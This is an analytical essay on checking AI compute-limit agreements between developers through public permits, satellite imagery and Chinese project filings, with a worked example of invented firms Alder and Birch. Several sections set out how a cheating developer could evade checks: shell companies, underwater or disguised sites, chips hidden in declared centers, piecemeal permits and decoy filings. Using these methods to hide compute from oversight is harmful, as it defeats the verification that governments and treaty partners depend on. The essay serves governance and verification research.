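One official filing confirmed progress that outsiders could already see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites a local government announcement that the fourth building had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Satellite images had shown the building structurally complete on June 7.

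Public announcements gave much earlier notice. Land clearing at Horinger began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and China Daily reported at the time that the site would be Huawei's biggest computing hub in North China. The first building was operating by June 2025, so the report gave 20 months' notice and named the owner, compared with 15 months' notice from local agreements at Abilene. In November 2024 China Daily also reported a planned capacity of 100 MW at a nearby center for Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance.

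Some Chinese project filings are visible too. Seetao's *In 2026, the total investment in eleven major projects exceeded 4 billion* (2026) lists eleven data center projects whose registration the authorities had approved, with a combined investment of 4.06 billion yuan, or roughly $570 million. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt, so that would pay for about 19 MW in total. The projects are tiny compared with Horinger, which suggests that the filing system covers small sites.

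Energy inspections are another possible source. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) announced inspections that include computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, and its notice refers to annexes that name the firms. The threshold is about 2 MW, since a standard rack in Chinese statistics is 2.5 kW.

| Place | What outsiders can usually read | Main gap for a rival |
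|---|---|---|
| US states | Air permits, deeds, some zoning and utility cases | Owners use shell companies; rules vary by state |
| England and Wales | Planning applications, owners of UK companies | Tenants |
| European Union | Totals for data center energy use; some national permits | Figures for individual sites are confidential |
| China | Announcements, some project registrations and inspection notices | Few public equipment lists |

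An agreement between an American and a Chinese developer would therefore be lopsided. The Chinese company could read the number and model of the generators at Abilene in a Texas permit, while the American company would have to count cooling towers in satellite images. Epoch AI says that without regulatory documents it can't predict a site's development as far ahead, especially if no buildings are under construction. The American company might reasonably refuse to rely on public records unless the agreement required both sides to disclose the same details.

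### Owners and tenants

Outsiders can often trace a shell company to the site's owner, but it is much harder to find out who uses the chips. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has public regulatory filings and a known owner, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in China that the data center company VNET runs and where ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

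A developer that has promised to use no more than 500 MW could rent another 200 MW without filing anything. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing capacity without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would make cloud companies check who rents their chips. Such a rule would reveal the customer directly to the government, but not to a rival developer.

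The agreement could require every party to list its sites, shell companies and leases. A rival then wouldn't have to identify the owner of every site from scratch. It could match the lists against known sites and investigate the large ones that nobody had claimed. Some of these would belong to companies outside the agreement, so an unclaimed site wouldn't by itself prove cheating.

### Time to act

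Past filings came anywhere from 50 months before first power to five months after it. Whether a filing comes early enough depends on what the rival wants to do. Asking a question may take a week, and a lawyer's letter or a complaint to a regulator may take a month or two. Building a matching cluster takes far longer. The sites covered earlier took 16 to 33 months to build, apart from xAI's.

Abilene's 15 months of notice would have been enough time to ask Crusoe and its customers about the site, but slightly too little for a competitor to build its own in response. The two months of notice at Colossus 2 would barely have been enough to ask about the site.

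Developers could fix much of this by promising to notify each other before energising a large site, say 18 months ahead. A rival could then use filings to check whether a notice was late or missing. A filing with no matching notice would be suspicious even if the site was within the size limit.

### Promises not to build and promises not to train

Filings are most useful for checking whether a developer has kept a promise not to build or energise a site above a certain number of megawatts. They are less useful for checking a promise not to train a model above a certain size, because a developer can break that promise at a site everyone knows about.

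Two of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. By late 2026 Abilene had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Assuming that training achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed:

1.02 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second

10²⁷ ÷ (8.1 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days

The site could serve customers for 50 weeks of the year and complete a forbidden run in the other two, and its permits would be the same as if it had served customers all year.

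For smaller sites, filings can help show what a developer can't do. A cluster with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to reach 10²⁷ operations at the same efficiency. A rival that knew the developer had no other chips could be confident that the developer wouldn't break the promise soon. But leading AI developers have far more computing capacity than that, so this reasoning can't rule out a breach by any of them.

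Outsiders usually rely on people to tell them how a site is used. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and currently has no plans to use the chips for training. VNET, by contrast, has said that its Ulanqab campus handles requests related to training. Either company could change how it uses its site without needing a different building.

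Researchers are working on more direct tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, including recordings of training hidden inside a workload declared as serving users. A developer would have to let someone attach such sensors to its chips. Even then, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think high-level measurements such as power draw are too coarse on their own to check compliance with a rule against a specific type of training.

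| Promise | How filings help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No site above a set number of megawatts | Much, for sites well above 10 MW | Hidden sites, exact start dates |
| No site above a set number of H100-equivalents | Somewhat | Which chips the developer installs |
| No training run above a set size | Little; they give a rough maximum | Whether the run takes place |
| Chips only for serving users | Hardly at all | What the chips actually do |

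### Hidden sites and the 10 MW threshold

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the declared uses of AI chips and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six main layers of evidence, which are security features built into the chips, two kinds of device attached to the chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Filings belong with open-source information, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites, which they treat only as supplements. In their view, a determined cheat could clearly get around such methods, or the methods cover too little to complete any part of the task.

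Filings can help even when a developer avoids them, because evading a weak check can expose a cheat to a better one. A developer that hid its cluster underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and somebody at that company could report it. Similarly, a developer that avoids a grid request by trucking in turbines needs a turbine supplier, drivers and a gas connection.

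In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. This is mainly because a 10 MW site needs large cooling equipment but fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket.

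The threshold comes from one study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 analysis of satellite images. His classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The study doesn't show whether the classifier would find sites of 5 or 8 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold relies on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more careful researchers may be able to find smaller sites.

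The threshold's chip count and power limit also correspond less closely than they used to. The 10,000 figure is based on H100 chips, but 10 MW of IT power can run about 26,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Rubins. The megawatt limit should last longer because it depends on heat.

Filings prove much less when a developer is deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They estimate, as a very rough upper limit, that about a million AI chips worldwide may have no traceable owner. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents but would make sense only for an operator that cared more about secrecy than cost. According to the paper, an ordinary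 industrial building would be the easiest disguise, because the deliveries and staff would surprise nobody.

A developer may not need a secret building to cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that chips could be hidden at a declared data center, in the server rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power the declared chips should draw with what the site actually draws. A permit can't replace that measurement because it gives only the site's power capacity, which would be the same whether the site had power to spare or was using it to run undeclared chips.

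Most of this work is about governments that are willing to spend heavily on deception. Filings should be more reliable evidence between companies in a country whose regulators enforce their rules on both. They should also be more reliable when the limit is high, since a promise to stay below 500 MW concerns sites 50 times the detection threshold. Some proposed international agreements are far stricter. One would forbid clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 5,000 H100-equivalents if it counts 8-bit operations, and another would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as 20 homes, so there would be no filing to find.

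### Whom developers hide from

American filings are informative partly because developers haven't been trying to hide their projects from treaty partners. They mostly hide them from land sellers, officials and neighbors, and many announce a project themselves once they have the land and the votes to approve it. They may also want to keep them from rivals, but so far a rival that learns of a site early can't accuse them of breaking an agreement.

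Developers also have good reason to describe their equipment accurately to regulators. A permit won't cover generators left off the application, and listing too many may subject the developer to stricter pollution rules.

China Money Network's *China’s Data Center Boom* (2026), summarizing a CNN report, says that data centers face no public opposition in China and that developers plan nearly 90 in the city of Ulanqab alone. Companies there therefore have different incentives and may prefer to boast about their projects. In August 2026 the energy company Envision announced that it had completed the world's largest single-site AI computing facility in Ulanqab, designed for a million AI chips and a million petaflops, according to China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

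If that figure refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 505,000 H100-equivalents, six times the estimate for Horinger. Yet three months later, after a broad search, Cottier and Bye thought only two Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Envision's was not one of them. The announcement probably describes what the buildings could eventually hold. Developers who want publicity are more open about names and places, but their figures for size may be less reliable than those in an American air permit.

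An agreement would give American developers a new reason to hide their clusters. A company that planned to cheat could apply for permits one building at a time, rent from a landlord with old permits or build in a country with fewer public records. It could also file for many sites it never meant to build, to waste a rival's time. Past sites are a poor guide to how well filings would expose such a company. Even if filings had revealed nine of the last ten large clusters in time, the company would copy whatever had kept the tenth from being found in time.

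The agreement could counter this by requiring the parties to list all their sites and shell companies. Leaving one out would then itself be a violation, whatever the site's size. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation. A developer that cheated would also still have to give up the easiest sites or take legal risks that its lenders might not accept.

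### Asking about a mismatch

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each promise to have no site above 300 MW of facility power in operation before January 2029. Every six months they exchange lists of their sites, with each site's address, shell companies and planned power. Alder compares Birch's list with public filings:

| Birch's site | Birch declares | Alder finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
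| Ohio | 280 MW, operating | Permit for 110 generators of 3 MW | Consistent |
| Texas | 150 MW in two buildings | Two buildings in the state register | Consistent |
| Virginia | 240 MW in three buildings by 2028 | Site plan for six buildings; permit for 180 generators of 3 MW | Mismatch |

The Ohio generators total 330 MW, or 264 MW if one in five is a spare, which fits the declared 280 MW. The same calculation for Virginia gives 432 MW, well above both the declared capacity and the limit.

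Birch may be cheating, but there are innocent explanations. It might plan to open the other three buildings after 2028, or another company might be renting them. The site plan could also be out of date. Suppose that Alder initially puts the chance that Birch is cheating at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It also assumes that a cheat would leave a mismatch like this 80% of the time and an honest developer 50% of the time, since plans change so often:

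1/19 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.084, or a chance of about 8%

The mismatch has barely changed Alder's view, and a public accusation would be foolish. But Alder now knows to ask which buildings will have power before 2029 and who will use the others. The best answer would be Birch's contract with its utility, if the contract states how many megawatts the site may draw in each year. A lease signed by another tenant would also help.

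Assume that an honest developer would produce such documents 90% of the time and a cheat 20% of the time, perhaps by forging them.

| What happens | Chance that Birch is cheating |
|---|---|
| Before Alder finds the mismatch | 5% |
| Alder finds the mismatch | 8% |
| Birch then provides the documents | 2% |
| Birch refuses or can't provide them | 40% |

Birch's answer matters far more than the filing did. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in a similar way, using satellite images to check governments' statements about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections (Wasil et al., 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Alder has no inspectors, so it would need Birch's permission to visit the site. If Birch refused, Alder could keep buying satellite images, but new foundations in late 2027 would be consistent with the site opening just before or just after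 the deadline.

The lists would contain plans that each company would rather keep from the other, and competitors that exchange such plans may break antitrust law. A neutral organization could hold the lists, compare them with filings and tell the other company only when a mismatch remained unexplained. Baker and colleagues expect third parties to be easier to trust with sensitive information but slower to set up.

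A site missing from Birch's list would be much stronger evidence than the extra buildings in Virginia. Suppose Alder finds an air permit for 400 MW of generators under a shell company whose address is Birch's head office, and neither the site nor the company is on the list. If 5% of honest developers would make such an omission by mistake and Alder would catch 50% of cheats this way, the chance that Birch is cheating rises from 5% to about 34% before Alder asks any questions. But a careful cheat wouldn't use its own address, so finding no such permit would reassure Alder very little.
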